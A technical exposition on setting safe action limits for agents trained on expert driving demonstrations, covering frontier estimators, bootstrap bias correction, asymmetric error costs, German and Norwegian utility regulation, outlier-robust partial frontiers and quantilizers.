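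Independence fails when experts influence one another. If ten cars follow a lorry round the bend, their speeds add little information beyond the lorry's speed. Independence also fails when a few experts supply most of the recordings. Ten drivers who take the bend 20 times each give 200 recordings, but if each driver has a settled habit, the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 200. A bootstrap that draws from the 200 recordings will then underestimate how much faster an eleventh driver might be.

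Recordings can be treated as draws from a single distribution only if they were made under comparable conditions. If half come from wet days and half from dry ones, the fastest will mostly come from dry days, and the bootstrap will estimate an edge that applies only to dry roads. Filtering the data can also distort the estimate. If the developers discard every drive above 60 km/h because it looks uncomfortable, the remaining data will probably be plentiful just below 60, and the bootstrap will give a narrow interval around an edge near 60 that the filter created.

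The last condition is that experts sometimes act close to the edge of the behaviour set. If experts become rarer towards the edge, both kinds of bootstrap correct too little. Reflection makes the smoothed density level off at the edge when it should keep falling, so artificial experts come close to the edge too often. Subsampling scales the shortfall by the wrong factor. With speed as the only variable and 1,000 drivers, going from samples of 126 to the full sample reduces the shortfall by a factor of 7.9 if speeds are evenly spread, but only by 2.8 if their density falls in a straight line to zero. Developers who assumed an even spread in the second case would find less than a third of the true shortfall on average.

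### Steps within one drive

Recordings of behaviour have a further complication, often absent from data on firms, in that successive rows can be nearly identical. A ten-second drive recorded ten times a second has 100 steps, so 200 drives give 20,000 rows, but each row differs little from the one before because a car cannot change speed much in a tenth of a second.

Suppose each driver holds a constant speed, and the developers resample rows as if they were independent. An artificial sample of 20,000 rows is virtually certain to include at least one of the fastest driver's 100 rows, so its maximum equals the observed one and the estimated shortfall is zero. A smooth bootstrap that treated the rows as 20,000 separate drivers would give only about a hundredth of the right correction if speeds are evenly spread.

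The developers should therefore draw whole drives and let n be the number of drives. If some drivers contributed several drives, the developers should draw drivers instead. Subsampling is easy to adapt this way. In the smooth bootstrap, they could give each drive the highest score it reaches at any step, and multiply all its speeds by the same factor when rebuilding the data. This keeps each artificial drive inside the observed hull and preserves the links between its steps.

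The power of 2/3 applies to independent points and may be wrong for whole drives. If every approach to the crest passes through all lengths of clear road from 60 m down to 10 m, n drives give n speeds at exactly 30 m, and the shortfall there may shrink like 1/n. The developers can check this by comparing subsamples of different sizes, all much smaller than n. Doubling the number of drives should cut the average gap by half if the power is 1, and by 37 per cent if it is 2/3.

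A simpler solution is to keep one point from each drive, such as the moment of hardest cornering or braking. This discards most of the rows, but if the drives are independent, the remaining points are too, as the proofs require.

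## Setting a limit when overshoot costs more than caution

After estimating the shortfall, developers still have to choose a limit for the agent. The corrected edge is usually a poor choice because an estimate that is right on average is too high in many individual samples, and an agent that relies on an overestimate may do something unsafe.

In the earlier example of 20 drivers on the new bend, speeds are evenly spread between zero and b, and the fastest driver did 57 km/h. We also assume that the drivers keep no margin, so b is the safety limit itself. This is the worst case, because any margin would put the safety limit above b.

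### How often a limit overshoots

Suppose the developers set the limit by multiplying the fastest recorded speed, M, by a factor k. The limit kM is above b whenever M is above b/k. All n drivers stay below b/k with probability k^(−n), so

P(overshoot) = 1 − k^(−n)

For the unbiased estimate of 59.85 km/h, k is 21/20, which gives the 62 per cent found earlier. If developers set limits this way for 100 bends, each with its own 20 drivers, about 62 of the limits would be too high.

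To overshoot only a share α of the time, they solve for k:

k = (1 − α)^(−1/n)

If α is 5 per cent, the limit is 57 × 0.95^(−1/20), or about 57.15 km/h. This is a *one-sided limit*, which guards against error in only one direction. The best estimate is that the record is 2.85 km/h too low, but the agent may exceed it by only 0.15 km/h.

A developer who accepts a 5 per cent chance of overshoot can use only about a twentieth of the estimated shortfall, whatever the sample size. With 200 drivers and the same fastest speed, for example, the estimated shortfall is 0.285 km/h and the permitted step is 0.015 km/h.

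The limit depends heavily on the assumed spread of speeds. If the density of drivers falls in a straight line to zero at b, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.053 and a limit of 60.0 km/h. But if developers use that factor when speeds are evenly spread, they will overshoot 65 per cent of the time. Even the factor behind 57.15 can be too large. If speeds are spread only between 40 km/h and a true edge of 58, it overshoots about 15 per cent of the time instead of 5. When developers are unsure of the spread, the cautious choice is to assume that experts are as common near the edge as the data allow.

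### Weighing the two errors

The 5 per cent was arbitrary. Developers can derive a figure from the costs of the two errors. Suppose each km/h of overshoot costs c_o and each km/h of needless caution costs c_u. Raising the limit L slightly adds c_o per km/h if b is below L, and saves c_u per km/h if b is above it. At the best limit, the two effects balance:

c_o · P(b < L) = c_u · P(b > L)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this means

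P(b < L) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best limit is therefore a quantile of the developers' belief about b. The same rule solves what operations researchers call the newsvendor problem, in which a shopkeeper must decide how many newspapers to order before knowing the demand.

The rule needs a belief about b. Suppose that before seeing any drivers, the developers give b a probability density proportional to 1/b, which makes an edge between 40 and 80 km/h as plausible as one between 80 and 160. If the edge is b, the probability density of a fastest speed of M is proportional to 1/bⁿ, provided that b is at least M. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/b^(n+1), from which

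P(b > x) = (M/x)ⁿ

The q quantile is therefore M × (1 − q)^(−1/n), or 57 × (1 − q)^(−1/20) for the 20 drivers.

| Cost of overshoot relative to caution | Accepted chance of overshoot, q | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 59.0 km/h |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 57.8 km/h |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 57.3 km/h |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | 57.15 km/h |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 57.03 km/h |

With this starting belief, the formula is the same as for the one-sided limit. A different starting belief would change the limit little. If the developers considered all values of b equally plausible, the limit for costs of 19 to 1 would rise by less than 0.01 km/h.

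The unbiased estimate of 59.85 km/h is the 62 per cent quantile. It would be the best limit only if overshoot were about 0.6 times as harmful as caution, so developers who use it treat overshoot as the less harmful error.

Going beyond the record gains little when overshoot is much worse than caution. If each km/h of caution adds a loss of 1 unit and each km/h of overshoot adds 19, setting the limit at the record of 57 km/h gives an expected loss of 3.00 units. The best limit, 57.15 km/h, reduces this only to 2.93, while using the unbiased estimate raises it to 20.9. If the two errors are equally bad, correcting the record is worthwhile, since a limit of 59.0 km/h reduces the expected loss from 3.0 to 2.1.

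### Harm that cannot be undone

The rule assumes that the harm from overshoot grows in proportion to its size. This is reasonable if driving slightly too fast makes passengers slightly uncomfortable, but not if going slightly too far takes the car over a cliff.

Suppose instead that any overshoot, however small, causes an equally bad crash. Raising the limit from 57.0 to 57.1 km/h then adds a 3.4 per cent chance of a crash for a gain of 0.1 km/h. If a crash is worse than driving 3 km/h too slowly, as it surely is, the best limit is exactly 57 km/h. Even if the developers know that the record is probably too low, they have no reason to go beyond it.

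The best limit is higher if small overshoots do little harm. Suppose the penalty for overshoot grows with the square of the excess, and an excess of 1 km/h is 19 times as bad as 1 km/h of caution. An excess of 0.1 km/h is then only a hundredth as bad as an excess of 1 km/h, and the best limit rises from 57.15 to about 57.37 km/h. The choice of limit depends mainly on what happens just beyond it, which recordings of safe driving do not show.

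The rule also treats the choice as final, although developers can usually revise a limit that is too low. Suppose the 19 to 1 ratio of the loss from overshoot to the loss from caution is based on keeping the limit for five years, but the developers expect enough new recordings to revise it after one month. The loss from caution is then only a sixtieth as large. If a single overshoot can do permanent damage within that month, the loss from overshoot is unchanged, so the ratio becomes 1,140 to 1. The best limit is then 57.0025 km/h, 2.5 metres per hour above the record. If overshoot did only temporary harm, the developers could reduce that loss too by lowering the limit at the first sign of trouble.

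The acceptable risk for each limit also depends on how many limits are set. If the developers accept a 5 per cent risk of overshooting on each of 100 bends, with separate drivers for each, the chance of overshooting on at least one is 99.4 per cent. To keep that overall chance at 5 per cent, they can accept only about 0.05 per cent on each bend, which leaves a step of 0.0015 km/h.

Some developers may refuse to set a finite c_o for irreversible harm. As c_o grows without bound, the best limit approaches 57 km/h, which keeps the agent within what experts have shown. The limit never falls below 57 km/h because the calculation assumes the recorded drives were safe.

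But treating overshoot as infinitely worse than caution makes sense only if caution is harmless. Khan and colleagues warned that overly cautious cars can cause collisions. If both errors can kill, the developers have to compare the two risks, and overshoot is again only finitely worse than caution.

### What the bootstrap permits

A bootstrap estimates the shortfall as the average gap between the artificial maxima and the observed one. By the same reasoning, developers setting a limit should instead use the gap that nearly all artificial samples exceed.

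Suppose the developers repeatedly draw 20 artificial speeds evenly between zero and 57 km/h. The average gap between the fastest draw and 57 km/h is 2.7 km/h, but in 5 per cent of the samples the gap is less than 0.15 km/h. For a 5 per cent chance of overshoot, the developers should add only 0.15 km/h to the record, which gives 57.15 km/h again.

At the blind crest, the bootstrap correction raised the estimated edge from 44 to about 46 km/h, which indicates that the hull is about 2 km/h too cautious. But the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the agent's score, 1.06, corresponds to an edge of only about 44.5 km/h. If the developers accept a 2.5 per cent chance of overshoot, the bootstrap therefore supports a step of only half a km/h.

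That 2.5 per cent is uncertain, because the smooth bootstrap's intervals missed the true score too often in Simar and Wilson's simulations. The method tended to underestimate the shortfall, so many of the misses would probably have made the limit too cautious, but the coverage figures do not show how often it would have been too high.

Small gaps are also the hardest part of the distribution to estimate. They depend on how the artificial experts are spread over the last fraction of a km/h, where there are few real experts and the smoothing largely determines the result. Plain resampling avoids overshoot only because most of its gaps are exactly zero, so at the 5 per cent level it allows no step.

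### How German regulators protect firms

Utility regulators face a similar choice when they use estimated frontiers to set binding cost targets for firms that run electricity and gas networks. An efficient firm cannot recover its costs if the target is too strict, and customers pay too much if it is too lenient.

The German regulator compares each firm's costs with the estimated minimum for a firm with the same tasks. A score of 90 per cent means the firm must cut 10 per cent of the costs compared. The regulator uses both DEA and *stochastic frontier analysis* (SFA), which fits a formula for costs and treats part of each firm's deviation from it as random error. It applies each method to two measures of cost, one with actual capital costs and one with standardised capital costs, so every firm has four scores.

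Until now, the firm has received the best of its four scores. In December 2025, the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), decided to use the better of two averages instead. According to Bundesnetzagentur documents on the draft rules, one is the average of the two DEA scores and the other is the average of the two SFA scores. The new rules apply to gas from 2028 and to electricity from 2029, according to VKU's *NEST-Festlegungen* (2026), a guide for municipal utilities.

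Suppose a firm scores 80 and 90 per cent under DEA, and 92 and 86 under SFA. Under the old rule it gets 92 and must cut its costs by 8 per cent. Its DEA scores average 85 and its SFA scores average 89, so under the new rule it gets 89 and must cut its costs by 11 per cent.

Taking the best of several uncertain scores gives firms a margin, because the highest score is likely to contain an error in the firm's favour. If the four errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the old rule would raise the average score by about 3.1 points and the new one by 1.2. The real errors are related because the scores come from the same firms, so the margins are probably smaller. In either case, the margin depends on how much the scores differ, not on how much worse it is to overshoot than to be too cautious.

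The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, considers the old margin too generous. Its *Hintergrundpapier zum NEST-Prozess* (2025) says that "best-of-four" is "worst-of-four" for network users. Its longer paper adds that the old rule encouraged firms to report inflated costs in the year that determines their future revenue. That paper also estimates that lowering a score by one percentage point reduces permitted revenue by about 0.6 per cent. Electricity distributors may collect 71 billion euros in total from 2024 to 2028, so an extra point for all of them would cost customers about 430 million euros.

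Three industry associations, BDEW, VKU and GEODE (2025), wanted to keep the old rule. They cite researchers who favour taking the better of DEA and SFA, but the new rule still does this. Their stronger argument is that averaging the scores from the two cost measures can penalise an efficient firm that has recently invested heavily. Such a firm has high actual capital costs, which can lower its score. The old rule let it use the score based on standardised costs, whereas an average keeps half of the distortion. They also note that a firm can now reach 100 per cent only if both its DEA scores are 100, because SFA never gives exactly 100 and the regulator will no longer scale SFA results up.

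An agent can apply an equivalent of the old rule by taking the lowest of several estimated limits. With 30 m of clear road at the crest, that would be the FDH limit of 38 km/h, rather than 44 km/h from DEA or 46 km/h from the bootstrap. The lowest limit overshoots only if all the others do too. But taking the lowest limit adds little protection if the estimates share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about which drives were safe.

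### A floor under the score

Germany also limits how much a firm has to cut. Under the Bundesnetzagentur paper on the drafts, the minimum efficiency score stays at 60 per cent, so no firm has to remove more than 40 per cent of the costs compared, however inefficient it appears. Few firms need this protection. Trinkner, Stritt and colleagues (2024) report an average score of 95.9 per cent for electricity distributors in the current period.

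For the few that do, BDEW, VKU and GEODE argue that the floor is too low. If capital costs make up a third of a firm's total and it cannot reduce them quickly, a score of 60 per cent requires it to cut its operating costs by 60 per cent, which they call impossible. The December decision also shortened the time for removing inefficiency from five years to three, so the largest yearly cut rises from 8 to 13.3 percentage points. Keeping it at 8 would require a floor of 76 per cent. They warn that harder cuts could leave firms without the staff and money to expand their networks. If so, the harm is not proportional to the error, much as with the cliff.

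The regulator's own reason for the shorter period is that it bases future revenue on costs in the third year, so a firm that still has inefficient costs then could carry them into the next period.

Developers could adopt a similar safeguard by capping the agent's step beyond the record, for instance at 1 km/h, regardless of the estimates. This cap would limit the damage from a badly wrong estimate but, like the 60 per cent floor, it needs a justification from outside the data.

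### Norway's average firm

Norway uses DEA in a different way. In RME (2025), the Norwegian energy regulator gives the formula for a firm's permitted revenue in 2026:

IR = 0.3K + 0.7K*

IR is the permitted revenue, K is the firm's own cost base, and K* is a *cost norm* derived from comparisons between firms. RME raised the weight of the norm from 60 to 70 per cent in 2023. Because the remaining 30 per cent is based on the firm's own costs, a norm that is 10 per cent too low lowers revenue by only about 7 per cent.

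To calculate the norm for local networks, the regulator first scores each firm with DEA. It then adjusts the scores for conditions such as forest, snow and coastal wind. Finally, it raises the norms until they add up to the industry's total costs. According to a factsheet from RME (2025), a firm of average efficiency therefore roughly covers its costs and earns about the reference rate of return.

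This last step removes most of the effect of DEA's bias on the overall level of revenue. Suppose two firms of equal size each have costs of 100, and their DEA scores are 95 and 75 per cent. Their preliminary norms total 170, so the regulator adds 15 to each, giving 110 and 90. If both scores were 5 points too high, the correct preliminary norms would be 90 and 70. The regulator would then add 20 to each and reach the same result, so bias still matters only where it differs between firms.

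Norway has also used the bootstrap, but not to set targets directly. Older model documentation from NVE, the regulator's parent directorate, warns that DEA scores are too high for firms with few or no similar firms to compare with. The regulator used bias-corrected scores only in the regression that estimates the effect of terrain and climate. It adjusted the firms' own scores for those conditions but did not correct them for bias. The description of the 2026 calculation mentions the regression but not the bootstrap, which the regulator may have stopped using.

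The regulator makes the comparison more cautious in two other ways. It builds the frontier from five-year averages, so one unusually cheap year has less influence on the target, and it compares local networks with fewer than 500 customers only with their own past results. Developers could similarly average several drives by each expert before building the hull, and avoid estimating a frontier where they have very few comparable demonstrations.

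Norway's final step is less useful for an agent. It works because the regulator wants the average firm to cover its costs, so the exact position of the frontier matters little. An agent limited to the average expert's speed would be well protected against overshoot, but it could not use the higher speeds that faster experts have shown to be safe.

### Errors that firms can contest

A firm given an impossible target can object before the target does its full damage. In a model that the economist Agrell (2024) presented at a Bundesnetzagentur event, a firm can pay to appeal to a court if its permitted revenue is infeasible, and the regulator bears a cost for regulatory failure. German network operators can take complaints about the new rules to a court in Düsseldorf. Vehicles have no similar safeguard, because a vehicle whose permitted speed is too high for a bend will leave its lane before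 anyone can correct the limit.

Appeals do not correct every error. BDEW, VKU and GEODE object that, under the draft rules, a court ruling that changes one firm's data would not lead to new scores for the others. But the regulator can at least repay lost revenue, and it reviews the model in every regulatory period.

Firms also have time to adjust. In the first year, according to VKU, their permitted revenue may include 67 per cent of the costs judged inefficient. This falls to 33 per cent in the second year and to zero from the third. During this time, a firm may discover that it cannot reach the target. Developers could likewise raise an agent's speed in stages, but, as with SafeOpt, this helps only if something measurable gets worse before harm occurs.

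## Mistaken demonstrations and differing conditions

Every limit so far has relied on the recorded drives being safe. Suppose one of the 200 drivers on the 250-metre bend took it at 105 km/h, above the assumed safe limit of 99, and nothing went wrong. The fastest recorded speed, which sets the agent's limit, would then be 105 km/h instead of 66. With an error this large, it makes little difference whether the developers add 0.15 km/h or 2.85 km/h to the fastest recorded speed.

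A bad recording can also raise the estimated limit in other situations. Suppose a fifth driver took the blind crest at 60 km/h with only 15 m of clear road, where the true limit is 34 km/h. Under free disposability, 60 km/h then counts as safe with any greater length of clear road, although the car needs 46 m to stop. DEA also raises the limit for shorter lengths, because it draws a straight line from driver A to the new point. With 12 m of clear road, it allows 36 km/h, although the true limit is about 31 km/h.

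If 1 per cent of demonstrations are unsafe, 100 independent ones include at least one unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63. Among 1,000, an unsafe one is almost certain. Collecting more recordings therefore reduces the shortfall but makes it more likely that they include an unsafe one. The bootstrap does not correct for this, because it assumes the observed hull lies inside the true frontier and so moves the hull's edge further out. CoCoRL also assumes every demonstration is safe.

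### Splitting deviations into noise and restraint

Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA), which the German regulator uses alongside DEA, allows recorded points to lie beyond the frontier. Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, examine its most common form. For a driver with speed y and clear road x, it becomes

log y = log g(x) + v − u

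Here g(x) is the frontier, for which the developers choose a formula with a few unknown coefficients. The noise v covers recording errors and luck, such as a tailwind, and follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ_v. The term u is never negative. Economists call it inefficiency, but for drivers it is closer to restraint. It follows a *half-normal* distribution, which is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_u whose negative half is folded onto the positive side.

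The developers observe only the difference v − u. They can separate the two parts because noise is symmetric and restraint is not. Noise alone would give log speeds with equal tails on both sides, while restraint lengthens the slow tail. Let T be the average cubed deviation of log speed from its mean, which measures this lopsidedness, or *skewness*. With half-normal restraint,

T = −0.218 σ_u³

and the frontier lies 0.798 σ_u above the average log speed. On the bend, where the drivers have no input to compare, suppose the average log speed corresponds to 55 km/h, the variance is 0.0107 and T is −0.00074. Then σ_u is 0.15 and the frontier is about 62 km/h. The remaining variance gives noise of about 5 per cent. The driver who did 66 km/h is beyond this frontier, and the model attributes the excess to noise. Most studies fit the model by maximum likelihood instead of this shortcut, but skewness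 remains the sign of inefficiency.

### When the assumed shapes are wrong

Suppose restraint follows an exponential distribution instead, so that most drivers hold back very little and a few hold back a lot. The same average, variance and T now give a frontier of 59 km/h and noise of about 7 per cent. To tell the two shapes apart, the developers would have to measure finer details of the distribution, which takes many more recordings.

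Acerenza and Rosas (2026), in *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier*, compare three shapes for the inefficiency distribution using data on 43 Philippine rice farms. At the median residual, estimated efficiency is 0.835 under two of the shapes and 0.803 under the half-normal. They then let the true distributions of noise and inefficiency differ from the assumed ones and ask which conclusions survive. Allowing any departure puts the worst case below the estimate, so the conclusion that efficiency is at least as high as estimated fails immediately, and its failure is not very informative.

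The results for fixed thresholds are more useful to developers. Under one of the assumed shapes, the conclusion that efficiency is at least 0.70 holds as long as the assumed density of the noise is nowhere wrong by more than 0.128. For a threshold of 0.80, the tolerance is only 0.028. If the density of inefficiency may also be wrong by 0.10, the first tolerance falls to 0.043 and the second to zero. Developers could use the same method to find out how wrong the assumed shapes can be before the analysis no longer supports a proposed speed limit.

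Even a correct model can fail in a particular sample. If chance makes the fast tail the longer one, the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ_u is zero, which implies no restraint and puts the frontier at the average. In Simar and Wilson's simulations with equal σ_u and σ_v, this happened in almost a third of samples of 100 and in 3.5 per cent of samples of 1,000. When σ_u² was half of σ_v², it still happened in about 22.5 per cent of samples of 1,000. They advise researchers in this situation to collect more data rather than change the model.

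With demonstrations, however, the wrong skewness can also be a sign of unsafe driving. If two of the 200 drivers on the bend drove at 100 km/h, T would rise from −0.00074 to about +0.0012. The estimated frontier would drop from 62 km/h to about 55, while the hull would extend to 100. The SFA limit is cautious here only by accident, because the two reckless drives lead the model to estimate that no driver holds back. *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) recommends checking the skewness first and then testing the tails before choosing the shapes. Developers should also look at the fastest drives individually.

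Zheng, Worku and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis*, make the model less sensitive in two ways. They add an error term for each observation whose accuracy is known, so a precise speed recording would count for more than a rough one. They also trim the data by giving each observation a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to the number of observations the user believes are sound, so the user still has to decide how many to trim. The program chooses the weights and the frontier together, so the observations that fit worst lose their influence. When they compared national income with life expectancy, DEA gave a flat frontier, as if extra income could not lengthen life, while their method with trimming gave a gradual rise.

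### The expected best of m drivers

Economists can also keep the hull's flexible shape and replace the best observation with something less extreme. The *order-m frontier* is the highest speed to expect among m drivers drawn at random from those with no more clear road than x:

ξ_m(x) = E[max(Y₁, …, Y_m) | X ≤ x] = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F(y | x)^m] dy

F(y | x) is the proportion of these drivers who drove at speed y or slower. As m grows, the order-m frontier approaches the full frontier. To estimate it, the developers sort the N recorded drivers with no more than x from slowest to fastest and take a weighted average of their speeds. According to Daouia and Gijbels, in *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling*, the i-th slowest driver gets the weight

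(i/N)^m − ((i − 1)/N)^m

These weights show how much one bad recording matters. The table shows how much the limit would change if the fastest of the 200 drivers on the bend had driven at 105 km/h instead of 66.

| Limit | Weight of the fastest driver | Rise in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order-25 | 12% | 4.6 km/h |
| Order-50 | 22% | 8.6 km/h |
| Order-100 | 39% | 15.4 km/h |
| Observed maximum | 100% | 39 km/h |

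A smaller m gives more protection but also lowers the limit when every demonstration is safe. Simar and Wilson describe choosing m by calculating the frontier for several values, such as 25, 50 and 100, and counting the observations outside each one. The analyst can then pick the m that leaves a chosen share outside, such as 5 per cent, or plot the share against m and look for a bend in the curve. Beyond the bend, the share falls more slowly, which suggests that the points still outside are extreme and possibly outliers.

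If speeds are evenly spread between zero and b, the order-m frontier is at b·m/(m + 1), and a share of 1/(m + 1) lies beyond it. With an m of 19, that share is 5 per cent. An agent's developers should leave a share beyond the frontier that is well above the share of demonstrations they think may be unsafe, because an unsafe drive beyond the frontier still raises the average that sets it.

### Using a quantile instead

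The *order-α frontier* is the speed that a share α of the drivers with no more clear road than x do not exceed. Daouia and Gijbels show how it relates to the order-m frontier. The fastest of m random drivers varies from draw to draw, and the order-m frontier is the mean of that highest speed. Its median is the order-α frontier with

α = (1/2)^(1/m)

When m is 25, α is about 0.973, so with 200 drivers the order-α limit is the speed of the sixth fastest. Five false speeds, however extreme, cannot raise it above the speed of the fastest genuine driver. By contrast, a single faulty recording of 10,000 km/h would raise the order-25 limit by about 1,170 km/h. Both frontiers resist moderate outliers, but only order-α resists arbitrarily large ones. With six false recordings, however, one of them could set the order-α limit. The order-m frontier is also statistically more precise, so Daouia and Gijbels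 recommend comparing the two. Similar arithmetic applies to an agent that takes the best of several imitated actions (best-of-n sampling) or picks at random from the best few per cent (a quantilizer).

For a fixed m or α, the errors of both estimators shrink like n^(−1/2), however many inputs and outputs there are. With five variables, halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations, versus 32 times for FDH. Plain resampling also works, because neither limit depends on the maximum alone. But both limits lie inside the behaviour set. If the developers let m grow quickly enough with the sample to reach the true edge, convergence becomes as slow as FDH's.

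At the crest, both methods have weaknesses at the two ends of the range of clear road. Daouia and Laurent (2026), in *Robust Frontier and Efficiency Analysis with frontiles*, trace these weaknesses to the condition X ≤ x. With 60 m of clear road, the comparison includes everyone who had less, and the limit is too cautious because many of those drivers were slow only because they could see less road. With 10 m, the comparison may include only 20 drivers, and the 97.3 per cent quantile of 20 speeds is the fastest one. One unsafe drive then sets the limit again, in the situation with the least room for error. The estimated limit can even fall as clear road increases. Daouia and Laurent describe newer versions of the methods that avoid the condition and whose limits never fall as clear road increases.

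*Convex quantile regression* also avoids it by fitting one curve to all the drivers. The curve must rise with clear road and flatten as it rises. To estimate the 95 per cent quantile, the program weights each km/h a driver is above the curve 19 times as heavily as each km/h below it. At most 5 per cent of the drivers are then above the curve. In simulations, Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022) found in *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* that this approach was generally more accurate than order-α, which did especially badly at low quantiles. A low order-α frontier may therefore be unreliable for setting a minimum speed, such as the one needed on the motorway slip road.

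### Wrong recordings and lucky drives

A recording of 105 km/h can be misleading for two different reasons. A faulty sensor may have recorded 105 when the driver was doing 66, or the driver may really have done 105 and been lucky. The noise term in SFA suits the first case if the sensor is as likely to read too low as too high. A second sensor or a video can also expose a sensor error.

In the second case, a better sensor only confirms that the driver did 105. The drive was reckless if the true limit is 99, but if the limit is 110, it was safe and is the most informative drive in the collection. As with the experts' margin, the developers can't determine which is true by modelling the speeds alone, so they need data on outcomes.

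Discarding drives that ended badly is not enough either. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drivers take the bend at a speed that causes a crash one time in fifty. On average, only 0.2 of these 10 drives end in a crash, so discarding crashes leaves about 98 per cent of the dangerous drives in the data. It also removes the evidence that the speed is dangerous. Developers should instead keep the crashes and compare crash rates at different speeds.

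Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a speed is safe. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a speed causes a crash less than once in 1,000 drives, developers need about 3,000 drives at that speed without a crash. Near misses and distances are more useful because every drive provides a measurement. If the developers require 20 cm between the tyres and the edge of the lane, they can reject a drive that left only 5 cm, even if the car didn't crash.

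Partial frontiers need no outcome data, but they protect only against rare unsafe behaviour. If 20 of the 200 drivers exceed the safe limit, the 95 per cent quantile is itself an unsafe speed, and the method treats some dangerous driving as ordinary expert behaviour.

### Wet roads and dry roads

A hull can be too large even if every recording is accurate and every drive was safe. Suppose drivers A to D approached the crest on a dry road, where the car brakes at 3 m/s², but that it brakes at only 1.5 m/s² on a wet one. C's 52 km/h with 40 m of clear road was safe in the dry. On the wet road, the car needs about 70 m to stop from that speed, so it would still be doing 34 km/h at the end of the clear road.

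Adding wet-road recordings to the same hull does not lower the limit, because slower drives never remove a faster one. Simar and Wilson express this by writing Ψ^z for the set of points that are attainable under condition z. The pooled set is the union of these sets:

Ψ = ⋃ Ψ^z

The union of the sets contains whatever is attainable under at least one condition. An agent on a wet road needs the set for wet roads. An agent that cannot tell whether the road is wet needs the intersection, which contains only what is safe on both wet and dry roads. At the crest, the intersection is the wet-road set.

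A *conditional frontier* compares each driver only with others who faced similar conditions. If the condition has a few distinct values, such as wet and dry, the developers build a separate hull for each and merge groups that are too small. If it varies continuously, like the road's grip, they use recordings within some distance h of the present value z. The FDH limit becomes

max { Y_i : X_i ≤ x and |Z_i − z| ≤ h }

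Narrowing h makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer recordings. Simar and Wilson put the number of usable recordings under the usual statistical rule for choosing h at the order of n^(4/(4+d)), where d is the number of continuous conditions. The table applies this to 1,000 drives at the crest and shows how many more drives would halve the FDH error. The figures again leave out constants.

| Continuous conditions | Usable recordings out of 1,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
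|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4 times |
| 1 | 250 | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 100 | 8 times |
| 3 | 52 | 11 times |
| 4 | 32 | 16 times |

One way to reduce this problem is to combine the conditions into a single index, as Simar and Wilson tentatively suggest. Rain, temperature and tyre wear all affect grip, so a measurement of grip could replace all three.

Conditional FDH also poses a problem for an agent because it takes the fastest drive within distance h, which will usually come from a slightly drier road. The developers can avoid this by treating grip as another input, like clear road. If more grip never makes a speed less safe, a wet-road recording also supports the same speed in the dry, but a dry-road recording gives no evidence about wet roads. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data, compared with 5.7 times for the conditional frontier.

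Pooling is harmless when a condition changes how often experts approach the edge but not where the edge is. Economists call this property *separability*. Many first score firms against a pooled frontier and then use a regression to estimate the effect of outside conditions, much as Norway's regulator does for snow and forest. Simar and Wilson object that these scores have no clear meaning unless separability holds. They describe a test for it, built like the one for convexity, and say that it often rejects separability.

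Passing this test is not enough to justify pooling demonstrations. On the gentle bend with a legal limit of 70 km/h, experts may drive at 70 in both wet and dry weather. The edge of the behaviour set is then the same in both, although the safety limit is lower in the wet.

Dividing the data by condition also weakens the protection against bad recordings. Among 1,000 drives, the 97.3 per cent quantile leaves out the fastest 27. If only 20 of those drives were on wet roads, the same quantile of that group is its fastest drive, so one reckless driver can set the limit for wet roads.

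## Limiting departures by how likely an expert is to act that way

The limits so far all set a boundary and let the agent act anywhere inside it. Developers can instead let the agent favour better actions but cap how much more often it takes any action than a *base policy* does. They measure the agent's departures from this base policy, which usually imitates experts. This cap requires no assumption about the shape of the safe set. If experts pass the crate on either side and never drive through it, a good imitation almost never drives through it, and neither does an agent that stays close to that imitation.

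### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

In *best-of-n sampling*, the agent draws n actions from the base policy, scores each one and takes the highest-scoring one. Suppose the base policy takes action a with probability p(a). Best-of-n can return a only if at least one of the n draws is a, which has probability at most n × p(a). No action therefore becomes more than n times as likely as under the base policy.

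Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed the *quantilizer*. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected score and picks at random from those that make up the top share q of the probability, keeping their relative probabilities. An action with probability p(a) under the base policy is chosen with probability p(a)/q if it is in the top share and zero otherwise.

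Both caps carry over to harm. If P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and c(a) is a cost that is never negative, then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a)

Suppose the base policy crashes on a bend with probability 0.0001, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then crashes with probability at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, or once in 100 drives. It reaches that limit only if all the dangerous actions are in the top-scoring 1 per cent. If danger is unrelated to the score, the crash probability stays at 0.0001, but a score that rewards speed will probably bring it closer to 0.01. The same factor of 1/q limits the increase in expected harm of any kind, so the developers do not have to know what might go wrong. For best-of-n, the factor is n.

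According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. If no action's probability may exceed 1/q times its base probability, an agent gets the highest expected score by raising the best actions to that cap until the probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-n gives some of the best actions less probability than the cap allows. Best-of-100 has the same worst case as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) it returns an action from outside the top 1 per cent.

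The bound is useful only if the base policy is known to be very safe. As noted earlier, 200 drives without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of 1.5 per cent. A hundred times that rate is more than 100 per cent, so the bound would rule nothing out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the base rate is below 0.01 per cent, developers need about 30,000 drives without a crash.

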